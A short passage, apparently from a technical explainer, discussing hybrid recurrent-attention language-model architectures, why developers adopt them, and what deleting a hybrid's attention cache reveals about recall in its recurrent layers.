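| Falcon-H1 | Mamba-2 | Both run side by side in each layer |

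Shen and colleagues also list Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron-3-Ultra, and note that such models reach trillions of parameters. Their developers have evidently concluded that most layers can do without full attention. Hybrids use less memory and generate text faster, so developers may choose them even if they are no better at learning from their prompts.

The adoption of these model families provides little evidence for purely recurrent models, because all of the families keep some attention. It isn't proof against purely recurrent models either, since a developer who can fix the retrieval gap with a few attention layers has little reason to spend a large training budget on fixing it another way.

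Afendulev and colleagues found that a hybrid with its cache deleted had no exact recall through its recurrent state alone, yet pure recurrent models do have some. The hybrid's recurrent layers were trained alongside attention and may never have needed to store exact items, so deleting the cache doesn't show what the same layers could learn on their own.
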